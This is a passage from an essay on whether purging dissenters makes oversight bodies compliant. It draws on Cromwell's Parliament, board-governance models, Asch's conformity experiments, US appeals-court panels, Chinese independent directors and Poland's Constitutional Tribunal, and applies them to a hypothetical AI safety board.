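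Cromwell held elections again, then purged the parliament they produced. Worden recounts that the parliament of September 1654 immediately attacked the new constitution because the army, not a parliament, had made it. Eight days after the parliament met, soldiers forced out the members who would never accept Cromwell's rule. The remaining members accepted him as head of the government, but they insisted that Parliament should decide his powers, and they did not endorse any of the laws he had issued before they met. He dissolved the parliament as soon as the constitution allowed, counting its five-month minimum term in lunar months.

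The next parliament gives more support to the idea that purges work. The government kept out many of its elected members, and in 1657 those who remained offered Cromwell the crown and a constitution with a wide measure of religious liberty. Worden argues that this happened because both sides had learned to compromise, so it is hard to say how much the exclusions contributed. But when this parliament met again in January 1658, Cromwell immediately lost control of it, and he soon dissolved it.

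### The second expulsion and the end of the purge

Cromwell died in September 1658. The following spring the army forced his son Richard to dissolve another parliament, removed him from power and invited the members it had expelled in 1653 to sit again. At first 42 of them did.

The restored Rump was no more obedient than before. On 12 October 1659 it dismissed Lambert and eight other officers, and the next day Lambert's soldiers shut it down. This time the army was not united behind the expulsion, which Massarella describes as a coup by one faction that split the army and then collapsed. By the end of December the Rump was sitting again.

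Early in 1660 people across the country petitioned for a "free parliament", one that soldiers had neither purged nor intimidated. Royalists and Presbyterians wanted different things from such a parliament, but Worden argues that they could work together because neither saw any other way to settle the nation's quarrels. George Monck, who commanded the army in Scotland and had marched it to London, let the members excluded in 1648 back into the House on 21 February. The order to strike the dissents from the House of Commons Journal came the next day. Charles II was king by the end of May.

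The purge depended on soldiers from beginning to end. The remaining members could have voted at any time to readmit the others, but they never ended the exclusion themselves, and it took a general with a different policy to end it.

### How historians have judged the Rump

The picture of the House as the army's puppet comes largely from people who hated both. Elton describes how many later historians instead dismissed events at Westminster as pointless and selfish, and focused on Cromwell's campaigns. He thought the Rump's bad reputation reflected only the bitterness of its enemies, including the army.

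Worden's book changed this by describing the Rump as a conservative body that wanted to live down its revolutionary origins and win back the Puritans whom the purge and the execution had alienated. In his account, it had few republicans by conviction and no organised parties, and it quarrelled with the army because it would not enact the reforms the army wanted. The evidence is limited, however. Roger Howell, in a review quoted by Worden's publisher, noted that no parliamentary diary survives for the period, so historians know far more about how the House voted than about what members said to each other.

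Fitzgibbons (2017), in *Rethinking the English Revolution of 1649*, thinks that Worden and others portray the members as too timid when they claim that the House abolished the monarchy late and reluctantly, for want of any better idea. Fitzgibbons replies that the House was preparing to govern without a king while Charles was still alive. On 9 January 1649 members approved a new great seal, the stamp that gave official documents their authority, with a map on one side and the House of Commons on the other, and no king. They also resolved that day to take the name of any single person out of legal writs. Four days later they stopped requiring officeholders in the City of London to swear loyalty to the king and his heirs.

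He also uses the votes on the House of Lords to question whether the returning members slowed things down. On 18 January the Commons refused by 25 to 18 to vote on whether to seek the Lords' agreement to its claim of supreme power. On 6 February, with some readmitted members now able to attend, it refused by 44 to 29 to take the Lords' advice on legislation. The share voting against the Lords rose slightly, from 58% to 60%, although the second proposal asked for less. The House then abolished the Lords and, the next day, resolved to abolish the monarchy, both without a division.

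Fitzgibbons accepts that a minority in the army and Parliament carried out the execution, and that it was unpopular. He disagrees with Worden mainly about how attached the other members were to monarchy, and he may well be right that they cared less about it than they claimed after 1660. That would make the House bolder, but not necessarily more obedient to the army. According to Worden, Cromwell resisted the abolition of the Lords, so members went further on that question than the army's most powerful politician wanted. They refused to go as far as he wanted on law reform and religion.

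Fitzgibbons's article also contains the most direct testimony that fear kept members quiet. Bulstrode Whitelocke, a lawyer and MP, claimed in his memoirs that opponents of the king's trial could do nothing in December 1648, "knowing they should be presently secluded the House". He complained that the officers were using the remaining members to do their dirty work. This is what we would expect from a deterred member, but Whitelocke wrote it after the Restoration, when he badly needed an excuse for having headed the list of the committee on proceedings against the king. Fitzgibbons points out that Whitelocke was also meeting Cromwell that week to plan the future government, and his account never mentions that they discussed saving Charles.

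Even if Whitelocke was telling the truth about December, the fear did not last. Within three weeks of the execution the House had turned down Ireton and Harrison for the Council of State, and nobody expelled a member for it. The purge secured one decision for the army, to abandon the treaty, which led to the trial. The army could have had more control by dissolving Parliament, as Ireton first intended. Worden argues in *Electoral reform* (1974) that by settling for a purge, Ireton preserved the institution that later defeated the army's hopes of reform.

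The Rump's only protection against being closed down was its usefulness to the army. It provided taxes and the nearest thing the army had to a lawful government during the wars in Ireland and Scotland. By April 1653 those wars were largely over, and the bill before the House might bring back the army's old opponents. The officers then expelled the members, which was the only way left to overrule a refusal.

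## Models and experiments on removing a dissenter

The army's purge was enough to reverse the treaty vote, but the remaining members later refused the army much of what it wanted. A small voting example shows how both can happen and what else has to change before a purged body approves everything.

### A worked example with five members

A hypothetical safety board of five members must decide whether to delay a release that is in fact dangerous. Two members are sceptics, and each votes to delay with probability 0.9. The other three tend to trust the company, and each votes to delay with probability 0.4. A delay needs at least three votes. We assume for now that the votes are independent, so one member's vote gives no clue to another's.

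Three combinations of votes produce a delay:

- Both sceptics vote for it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and at least one trusting member joins them (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). The chance of this is 0.81 × 0.784 = 0.635.
- Exactly one sceptic votes for it (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18) along with at least two trusting members (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352). The chance is 0.18 × 0.352 = 0.063.
- Neither sceptic votes for it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) but all three trusting members do (0.4³ = 0.064). The chance is only 0.0006.

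These add up to 0.699, so the board delays the release about 70% of the time.

If the company replaces the sceptics with two more trusting members, each of the five votes for a delay with probability 0.4, and the chance of at least three such votes is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317, or about 32%. If the company leaves the two seats empty, two votes out of three are enough, and the chance is the 0.352 worked out above, or about 35%. The smaller board is slightly more likely to delay because, when each member leans towards approval, a larger group is more likely to approve.

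Finally, suppose the removals frighten all five board members, old and new, so that each votes for a delay with probability 0.1. The board then delays a dangerous release about 0.9% of the time (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086).

In this example, deterrence does more than replacement to turn the board into a rubber stamp. Replacing the sceptics causes the larger drop in the share of dangerous releases the board stops, 38 percentage points compared with 31 from the fear that follows. But after the replacement alone, the board still stops nearly a third of dangerous releases, so the company cannot count on its approval. Once fear takes effect, the board stops fewer than one in a hundred, which makes it very close to a rubber stamp.

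That conclusion depends on who the replacements are. If the company appoints two loyalists who would never vote for a delay, all three trusting members must vote for one, and the chance of a delay falls to 6.4% even if no one is afraid. The conclusion also depends on how strong the fear is. If fear only lowers each member's probability of voting for a delay from 0.4 to 0.3, the five-person board still delays 16% of the time.

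The voting rules also matter when seats are empty. If a delay needs three votes however many members are sitting, all three remaining members must vote for it, so the chance of a delay is again 6.4%. If the release needs three votes instead, any one of the three can block it, and the chance of a delay is 78%.

### When members vote alike

Members of a real board read the same briefings, often written by the company, and listen to one another, so their votes are correlated. In the extreme case, the three trusting members always vote together, for a delay with probability 0.4 and against it otherwise. The two sceptics then never affect the outcome, because the other three are already a majority.

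| Board | Delays if votes are independent | Delays if all but the sceptics vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Two sceptics, three trusting members | 70% | 40% |
| Sceptics replaced by trusting members | 32% | 40% |
| Sceptics' seats left empty | 35% | 40% |
| All five members frightened | 0.9% | 10% |

When members' votes are correlated in this way, removing the sceptics matters less. A frightened board also becomes a little less predictable, because its members sometimes all object at once. If members voted as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, the board would delay 55% of dangerous releases before the removal, 36% after the sceptics were replaced and about 5% once everyone was afraid.

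Votes can also be linked because the sceptics persuade other members. Perhaps the trusting members vote for a delay with probability 0.4 only because they have heard the sceptics' case, and would drop to 0.3 without it. Replacing the sceptics would then cut delays to 16%, again with nobody afraid. A removal can therefore make the remaining members less willing to dissent, either by frightening them or by depriving them of an ally's arguments and support. Economists have mostly used formal models to study the fear, while psychologists have used laboratory experiments to study the loss of an ally.

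### Directors who can lose their seats

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modelled a two-member board whose chief executive can eject hostile members. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, summarise the result as members becoming reluctant to oppose management and often voting unanimously in its favour.

A director who thinks the chief executive is doing badly gains from voting against her only if the vote succeeds. If it fails, she stays and he loses his seat. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the seat would hurt him three times as much as removing a bad chief executive would benefit him. He should then vote against her only if he thinks the vote has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. Otherwise he keeps quiet, even though he thinks she is doing badly.

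Warther's result means that a long run of unanimous votes can come from a board on which nobody has ever lost a seat, because the threat alone was enough. But with only two members his model can say little about how directors on a larger board guess at one another's intentions. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu take up that problem with a board of any size, in a game that runs as follows:

1. The chief executive is either good or bad, and the directors do not know which. Each director receives a private signal, which is right more than half the time. Apart from depending on the same truth, the signals are independent.
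2. The directors discuss her. Each can report his signal honestly or lie, and there is some chance that she later finds out what he reported.
3. They vote, and a simple majority fires her and hires a replacement.
4. If she survives, she can punish any director who voted against her, for example by not renominating him. She can also punish those whose criticism in the discussion she has discovered. Every director also loses money if the company ends up with a bad chief executive, because he owns shares in it.

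If there were no punishment, every director could safely speak and vote as he believed, and adding directors would improve the decision because each one brings more information. With punishment, a director's choice depends on a ratio. On top is the expected penalty for speaking up, which is its size multiplied by the chance that the chief executive finds out. Underneath is what he loses if the company has a bad chief executive. Honest voting is possible as long as this ratio stays below a threshold, which Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu calculate from the position of a director with a bad signal:

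threshold = (chance that a majority have bad signals ÷ chance that they do not) × (chance that she is bad − chance that a replacement would be bad)

Suppose five directors start out thinking that the chief executive and any replacement are each as likely to be good as bad. If each signal is right 80% of the time, the threshold is about 1.3, so honesty can still be worthwhile for the directors when the expected penalty is somewhat larger than the loss from a bad chief executive. If each signal is right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to about 0.24, and an expected penalty a quarter the size of that loss is enough to silence them. Evidence about the risks of an unreleased AI model is often ambiguous, which would put a safety board closer to the second case.

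Above the threshold, every director praises the chief executive and votes to keep her regardless of his own signal. The board is then a complete rubber stamp, even though most directors may privately think she should go. She has nobody to punish, because nobody has dissented. In this model, removing a director would affect the others only if they learned something from it, such as that the penalty was heavier than they had thought or that fewer colleagues would support them.

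The model also predicts that good public news about the company can make the board worse at its job, because a director with private doubts expects his colleagues to back the chief executive and leave him to dissent alone. Bad public news has the opposite effect, which may be why boards often wait for visible damage before they act. In the model, secret ballots do not solve the problem if the chief executive can respond to a hostile vote by trying to replace the whole board.

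Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu think the same reasoning applies to other yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a takeover, but only with the extra assumption that the chief executive punishes dissenters less when the majority sided with them. A board that fires a chief executive also ends her power to retaliate, but she keeps that power if the board only blocks a release. If she can punish a winning majority as easily as a lone dissenter, directors who want to refuse a release are no safer in a majority than alone.

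The model also relies on shares to give directors a reason to speak. Giving members more shares would be an odd way to strengthen a safety board, since a risky release may raise the share price. But Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu allow the loss to include damage to a director's reputation, which is a more plausible motive for safety overseers who hold no stock.

### A chief executive who bargains over vacancies

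A chief executive does not have to remove anyone from the board if she can influence who fills the next vacancy. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) try to explain how boards that the chief executive helped choose can still sometimes monitor her.

They assume that a board monitors well only if it is independent, and that its independence depends on how the existing directors and the chief executive bargain over vacancies. The directors judge her ability from past results, as the working-paper version makes explicit. Good results make her look better than anyone the company could hire in her place, so the directors want to keep her. When a seat falls vacant, she can use that advantage to get a director who will watch her less closely, and the larger her advantage over likely successors, the more the bargain favors her.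 Poor results weaken her position, and the directors can then insist on a more independent director.

The board should therefore grow steadily weaker as long as the chief executive keeps succeeding. Each step may look harmless, because no director votes against his own judgement out of fear. Dissenters leave when their terms end and are not replaced by people like them. Some evidence suggests that chief executives do have this influence. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu cite survey work by Lorsch and MacIver in which chief executives had a major say in choosing new directors, and a 1997 news account of an outside director who was not renominated after he criticised management.

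Ordinary investors may reasonably accept weaker monitoring of a proven manager in order to keep her. Weaker monitoring is harder to defend when the board is meant to protect the public, because good commercial results do not show that a company's products are safe. Even if the directors are right about her talent, they could give up the independence they will need to refuse her later.

The model also implies that real boards are hard to study. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) argue in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* that whatever determines a board's membership usually affects its conduct too. If boards with few dissenters approve more of management's proposals, the lack of dissent may have caused the approvals, or a trusted chief executive may have caused both. Even a board that looks badly designed may be the best the company could get in its circumstances.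 Researchers can rule out such shared causes by choosing at random who loses an ally, which is hardly possible with a company's directors but easy with students.

### Losing an ally in Asch's experiments

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny what they could plainly see because everyone else in the room did. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students. Asch had coached all but one of them, the real subject. The experimenter showed the group a card with a single line and a card with three lines, and each student said aloud which of the three matched the single line. The subject sat near the end of the row and heard most of the other answers before giving his own. On 12 of the 18 trials, the coached students all chose the same wrong line.

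People who match lines by length without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects in Asch's main series accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of cases. About a quarter never accepted it, while some did nearly every time.

The error rate rose from 3.6% against one opponent to 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities, of up to fifteen, raised it little further.

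An ally made much more difference. When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. In one variation, a dissenter who always chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's still cut the subjects' errors to 9%. A milder dissenter, whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's, reduced the majority's effect by only about a third.

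Asch then took the ally away. In one version the ally answered correctly for the first six trials, and 18 of the 27 subjects were completely independent during those trials. When he began to give the majority's answers, the subjects' errors rose at once to about the level of people who had faced a unanimous majority from the beginning, so having had an ally earlier did not help them resist alone.

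Asch suspected that subjects were reacting to the desertion, so he ran another version in which the ally left the room. To avoid suspicion, the experimenter announced beforehand that the ally had an appointment with the dean. Errors still rose after the ally left, but less sharply than when he had changed sides.

In another variation, the whole group began by answering correctly, then members switched to the wrong answer a few at a time until the subject was alone on the sixth trial. Subjects almost always stayed independent while anyone still agreed with them, and began to conform when the last ally was gone. Removing dissenters might therefore have little effect on the people who remain until the last one is removed, when the effect could be large.

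The ally who leaves the room is the closest match to a director who loses her seat, and also resembles the members who withdrew from the Commons in 1648. The ally who changes sides is more like a dissenter who keeps her seat but starts voting with management. If boards behave like Asch's groups, a company would weaken the remaining sceptics more by winning over or frightening one of their allies than by removing that ally.

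But the student who left for an appointment was not being punished for his answers, and the subject had no reason to think he might be next. Asch therefore measured the effect of losing support without the threat of punishment. Expelling a director for dissent could have a larger effect than Asch found, though his figures can't be used to estimate how much larger.

His interviews also help to distinguish subjects who yielded out of fear from those who were persuaded. Some who yielded had quickly decided that the majority was right. Others thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves and wanted to hide it. Some of those who held out had come to believe the majority was correct, but felt obliged to report what they saw. All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with directors' own accounts of their independence.

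### Repeating Asch

Asch's main result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five coached students in each group and 202 usable subjects. The subjects gave the wrong answer 33% of the time when the group did. Franzen and Mader also cite an earlier analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which 59% of the students conformed at least once. They conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, which may matter for boards whose members think of one another as colleagues.

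*Manufacturing Pessimism* disputes the common view that these results show people blindly follow others, because about 68% of the answers in Asch's critical trials were independent. It adds that some subjects may have gone along because they were unsure of the task, not because they feared disapproval. Even if only a minority conform, however, the effect may matter on a five-member board, where two people giving in can change the result.

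Asch's subjects had nothing at stake, so Franzen and Mader offered about half of theirs one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The error rate was 25% with the payment and 33% without it. Earlier studies that they review found mixed effects of money. In one, by Baron and colleagues, a possible $20 prize cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The samples were small, but if the pattern is real, raising the stakes of a difficult safety decision might make directors rely more on one another.

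Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five political questions after the coached students had answered. When the group favoured giving Swiss trade unions more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. Across all five questions, the average gap between subjects pushed towards yes and those pushed towards no was 38 percentage points. Because nobody answered the questions alone, the gap does not show what share of subjects abandoned their own opinion. It does suggest that group pressure affects answers on matters of judgement as well as on the length of lines, and most decisions about releasing a product are matters of judgement.

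In all these trials the coached students agreed with one another. The Bern experiment therefore supports Asch's finding about standing alone, but it did not repeat the versions in which an ally leaves or changes sides. Those results still rest on Asch's small groups from the 1950s.

### Real dissent and a devil's advocate

A company that has lost its critics might ask one of the remaining directors to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a real dissenter.

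Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, then read arguments they believed came from other people but which the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also preferred a low award. In some groups, a third person agreed. In the others, that person argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were worded identically in both cases. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts, which the researchers counted and sorted into the participants' own ideas and those that repeated what others had said.

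Neither the sincere dissenter nor the devil's advocate was real, so the only difference was whether participants believed that somebody meant the argument. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarises an earlier comparison in which people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. It compared sincere dissent with devil's advocates whose own opinion was unknown, those known to agree with the side they had to argue, and those known to disagree with it. Sincere dissent did better than all three.

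In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, because nothing they say could change that person's mind. She also says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, which fits Asch's result with the ally who was wrong.

If this carries over to boards, a company cannot fully make up for removing a sceptic by giving someone else the sceptic's role. But Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and solutions, not whether a group with a sincere dissenter was more likely to refuse something a powerful person wanted. A devil's advocate may still be better than nobody, since an assigned critic can bring up facts the others have missed.

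### From students to directors

The students had no seats to lose, so these experiments do not test the mechanism in Warther's model and cannot be used to estimate the drop from 0.4 to 0.1 that produced most of the effect in the voting example.

Franzen and Mader acknowledge that their subjects were students who did not know the others in their group. They leave open whether pressure is stronger among people who know each other or whether friends find it easier to disagree. Directors may have worked together for years and can call each other before a meeting to find out who else has doubts. They also have legal duties and professional reputations, which could make them either bolder or more cautious. If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, a successful chief executive has also helped to choose them, possibly because they seemed unlikely to object.

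The tasks also differ. Asch's subjects could see the right answer and only had to say it. A director deciding on a release usually has incomplete test results and an estimate of risk that experts dispute. Much of that information comes from the managers who want the release. Giving way to the majority may then be reasonable, because the others might know something she does not.

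## Voting records of courts, company boards and public committees

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely choose at random who loses an ally. But US federal appeals courts assign judges to panels at random, which gives researchers something close to an experiment.

### One judge from the other party

Three judges, drawn at random from the court's members, usually hear a federal appeal. They hold office for life, so nobody can punish a vote by declining to reappoint them. On some panels, presidents of the same party appointed all three judges, while on others a president of the other party appointed one judge, whom the other two can outvote.

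Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, tested whether a lone opponent changes what such a panel decides. They collected decisions from 1991 to 1995 by the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which hears many challenges to federal regulations. All the cases involved the *Chevron* doctrine, a Supreme Court rule, abandoned in 2024, that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Cross and Tiller assumed that Democratic appointees were liberal and Republican appointees conservative. They classed an agency's policy as liberal if an industry group challenged it, and usually as conservative if a public-interest group or an individual did.

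Following the doctrine was easy for the majority when it led to a result they probably liked, but harder when it meant upholding a policy they probably disliked. The table gives the number of cases in which each type of panel followed the doctrine.

| Panel | Majority probably liked the policy | Majority probably disliked the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
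| One judge from the other party | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

Panels with an opponent on them were almost twice as likely to follow the doctrine when it went against the majority's politics. The gap of about 29 percentage points is statistically significant, but one of the groups had only 21 cases, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 51 points. A regression on the full sample that controlled for the majority's party and the year gave a smaller effect of 17 points. If having an opponent made no difference, an effect at least that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

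Cross and Tiller call the lone judge a whistleblower because she can expose a majority that bends the law, for example by publishing a dissent that leads a higher court to reverse the decision. They doubt that fear of reversal explains much, because the Supreme Court reviews very few cases. The Court also leaned conservative at the time, so Republican judges had little to fear from it, yet Republican majorities often upheld liberal policies. They think it more likely that a colleague's objection makes the majority notice that it has been reasoning toward the result it wanted. They also checked whether a single moderate Republican who sided with Democrats could have produced the pattern, but the Republican who appeared most often on those panels was David Sentelle, who had a reputation as a staunch conservative.

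The opponent's influence seems to have depended on whether the law supported her position. When the doctrine favoured the majority, mixed panels followed it at least as often as one-party panels did, so majorities were not simply making concessions to keep a colleague happy. Similarly, a member of a safety board may have more influence if the company has written down in advance what would justify stopping a release.

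However, vote-counting alone could produce the same figures. Suppose that each judge from the majority party independently follows an unwelcome doctrine with probability 0.387. At least two judges on a panel of three will then follow it 33% of the time. If an opponent who always follows the doctrine replaces one of them, only one of the other two needs to join her, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.613², or 62%. Cross and Tiller found the same two percentages, but no judge in this example influences another. Real appeals judges discuss their cases and seldom dissent, so their votes are hardly independent. Still, the results of cases cannot rule out this explanation, and only individual votes can show whether judges behave differently depending on who else is on the panel.

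Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined individual judges' votes. In many areas of law, including sex discrimination and environmental regulation, they found that judges voted more predictably along party lines when sitting with two colleagues from their own party, and less so when sitting with two from the other. In abortion and death penalty cases, judges of the two parties voted differently, but their colleagues' party had little effect on their votes. Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006), in *Studying Judges with Numbers*, add that the law constrains judges from both parties even in hard cases.

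Scholars disagree about why colleagues influence a judge's vote. The law professor Pauline Kim argues that judges on a panel adjust to the views of the full appeals court, which can rehear their case. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, reply that her account neglects how judges use legal doctrine to persuade and bargain with one another.

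These judges had no fear of losing their seats, so that fear cannot be the cause, whichever explanation is right. The court studies are good evidence that removing a dissenter can weaken a body without frightening anyone. They are also evidence against the strongest version of the claim that removing dissenters turns overseers into rubber stamps, since panels with no opponent still followed an unwelcome rule a third of the time, and judges held to their views without an ally on the questions they probably felt most strongly about.

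### Directors who join after the chief executive

Company directors are not assigned to boards at random, and in most countries only the people in the boardroom see how they vote. Researchers therefore have to judge a board by what happens to the company and its managers.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director "co-opted" if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office, because she may feel loyal to the chief executive who helped choose her. In their sample of companies from the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, co-opted directors held an average of 47% of board seats from 1996 to 2010.

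Boards with a larger share of co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. An increase of one standard deviation in that share weakened the link between bad performance and forced departure by about two-thirds. If a bad year normally raised the chance of dismissal by three percentage points, for example, it would raise it by only one after such an increase. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay was no more closely tied to results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. Coles and colleagues interpret the extra spending as a sign that managers could pursue projects a stricter board would have stopped.

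Company law and stock exchange rules put great weight on independent directors, who have no other significant ties to the company. In this study, the share of independent directors on a board explained little about how closely it supervised the chief executive. Independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive supervised her much as insiders did. Boards with more independent directors who had joined before her tended to supervise her more closely, and such directors made up about 35% of the average board. A director can therefore meet every formal test of independence and still be a weak check on a chief executive who helped recruit them.

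A chief executive's success could explain part of this pattern. One who does well keeps the job longer, so more directors join during her tenure. The board may also have good reason to trust her, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts. Coles and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time and checked that the chief executive's tenure was not driving the results.

They also used a 2002 rule change, in which the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ required most of a listed company's directors to be independent. Companies that fell short mostly appointed new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. The rules therefore raised the share of co-opted directors for a reason that had little to do with the chief executive's performance. The main findings largely held up here too, which makes it more likely that co-option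 itself weakens supervision. This also suggests that a reform meant to strengthen boards may have partly weakened them.

Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. This crude measure must include some people who left willingly and miss some older ones whom the board pushed out. Co-option also doesn't measure the removal of dissenters, because a new director may have replaced someone who retired or filled a seat added when the board grew. The study is better evidence about what happens when a board's membership gradually turns over under one leader, even if that leader never expels anyone.

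*The bright side of co‐opted boards* interprets similar evidence more favourably. It finds that companies with more co-opted directors innovate more, with co-opted independent directors accounting for most of the effect, and that these companies tie the chief executive's pay and job less closely to performance. Both studies therefore find looser supervision, but they differ over whether it is bad. Managers who don't fear for their jobs may be more willing to try things that could fail, and shareholders may profit from that.

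### Chinese directors who vote against management

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose which independent directors dissented, on what proposal and why, while other countries keep such votes private. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected all the disclosed dissents up to 2012 and found 859 proposals, at 609 board meetings, on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs majority support to pass.

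Dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and about 6% of independent directors dissented at least once in those years. The dissenter was alone on two-thirds of the disputed proposals. The boards still passed 92% of these proposals. Management or the controlling shareholders had sponsored almost everything that came to a vote.

These boards blocked so little that, by that measure alone, they were close to rubber stamps. But when a director's dissent was announced, the company's share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market, press coverage rose sharply, and banks lent the company less over the following year. The securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. Directors who lost the vote had therefore still warned people who could act on the information. They could do so because the law made their objections public. A dissent recorded in confidential minutes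 would have warned nobody outside the company.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not affect the result. About 34% of these votes were dissents. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and people who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors dissented less if they had a social tie to the company's leaders, such as service in the same military unit or a shared home city or province.

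Chinese directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company, so only first-term directors need management's goodwill to be reappointed. Jiang and colleagues found that first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors voting on the same proposal. That gap is a rough measure of how much the need for reappointment deters dissent. Greater experience does not seem to explain the gap, since it remained after they accounted for each director's time in the industry. The gap may understate the deterrence, because the directors who reach a second term are those whom management was willing to keep.

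**What happens to them.** First-term directors had some reason to be careful:

| Outcome | Dissenters | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the end of the term | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Reappointed | 44.6% | 55.6% |

Dissent roughly doubled a director's odds of leaving early, compared with colleagues on the same board. Dissenters who also sat on other boards left those at about the same rate as their colleagues there, so they do not seem to have simply tired of being directors. The extra departures were concentrated among younger and less well-known directors.

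Nearly nine in ten dissenters nevertheless served out their terms. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues who had voted in favour. When the regulator punished a company, a director who had dissented had an estimated 31% chance of a personal penalty, compared with 44% for independent directors at punished companies generally, though this result is only weakly significant.

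*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, by contrast, finds that vigilant Chinese directors tend to lose directorships and gain nothing from their reputation in the long run. It suggests that companies may prefer lax supervisors because managers can control them more easily. Both studies find that directors can lose a seat for objecting, and they disagree mainly about whether other companies make up for that loss.

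Fear can also make directors more willing to object. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a recent study of Chinese boards, finds that independent directors vote against management more often after the regulator has penalised another director in their network for negligence. The effect is long-lasting and is stronger when the two directors share personal characteristics. Models in which only the chief executive can punish a director leave out this pressure. Directors' votes may depend on whether they fear management or the regulator more.

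**Disagreements that never reach a vote.** When Jiang and colleagues widened the comparison to include similar boards on which nobody had dissented, the gap between first-term and second-term directors disappeared, and first-term directors appeared slightly more likely to dissent. Jiang and colleagues explain that managers are less likely to put forward a bad proposal when they expect directors to fight it, so second-term directors, who are readier to object, see fewer proposals worth objecting to.

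The surveillance court's draft applications posed the same problem, and here it changes a statistical result. After a company removes a feared critic, recorded dissent could even rise for a while, because the remaining directors would begin to see worse proposals.

### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Company boards usually change one seat at a time. In Poland after 2015, a new government replaced enough judges on the constitutional court to change its majority.

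Poland's Constitutional Tribunal can strike down laws, and parliament elects its 15 judges for nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before they lost an election, the governing parties chose five new judges, including two for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of them. The new parliament, where the Law and Justice party had a majority, elected five others, and Duda swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had validly filled three of the five seats. In March 2016 it also struck down a law that would have changed the Tribunal's procedures. The government refused to publish the judgment.

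At first the government ignored the Tribunal, which was still independent. It gained control of the Tribunal from December 2016, as older judges finished their terms. Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges the new parliament had elected, became the Tribunal's president and allowed the three judges in disputed seats to hear cases. The constitutional lawyer Wojciech Sadurski says the Tribunal became an enabler of the government.

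The Tribunal's best-known rulings support that description. In 2017 it found fault with the existing rules for the council that nominates judges, which helped the government remake the council. In October 2020, in a case brought mainly by governing-party MPs, it ended legal abortion on the ground of severe foetal defects. Attempts to tighten the abortion law had repeatedly stalled in parliament. A year later, at the prime minister's request, it held that parts of the European Union's treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. In these cases the Tribunal gave politicians on the government's side results they had not obtained, or could not obtain, by passing a law, which went beyond approving what the government had already done.

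The new judges were not completely obedient. Piotr Pszczółkowski, whom the new parliament had elected in December 2015, dissented from both the abortion ruling and the one on European law. In 2023 a group of judges denied that Przyłębska was still president. For months the Tribunal could not assemble the 11 judges it needed to rule on a judicial reform, which the government wanted in force to receive EU money. As in the hand-picked assembly of 1653, quarrels among friendly appointees had made the body useless to its patrons.

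The list of rulings also leaves out cases that people withdrew or never brought. Adam Bodnar, then Poland's commissioner for human rights, withdrew several applications because of which judges would decide them. If critics of the government stay away because they expect to lose, the court has fewer chances to rule against the government, and its record cannot show how it would have decided the missing cases.

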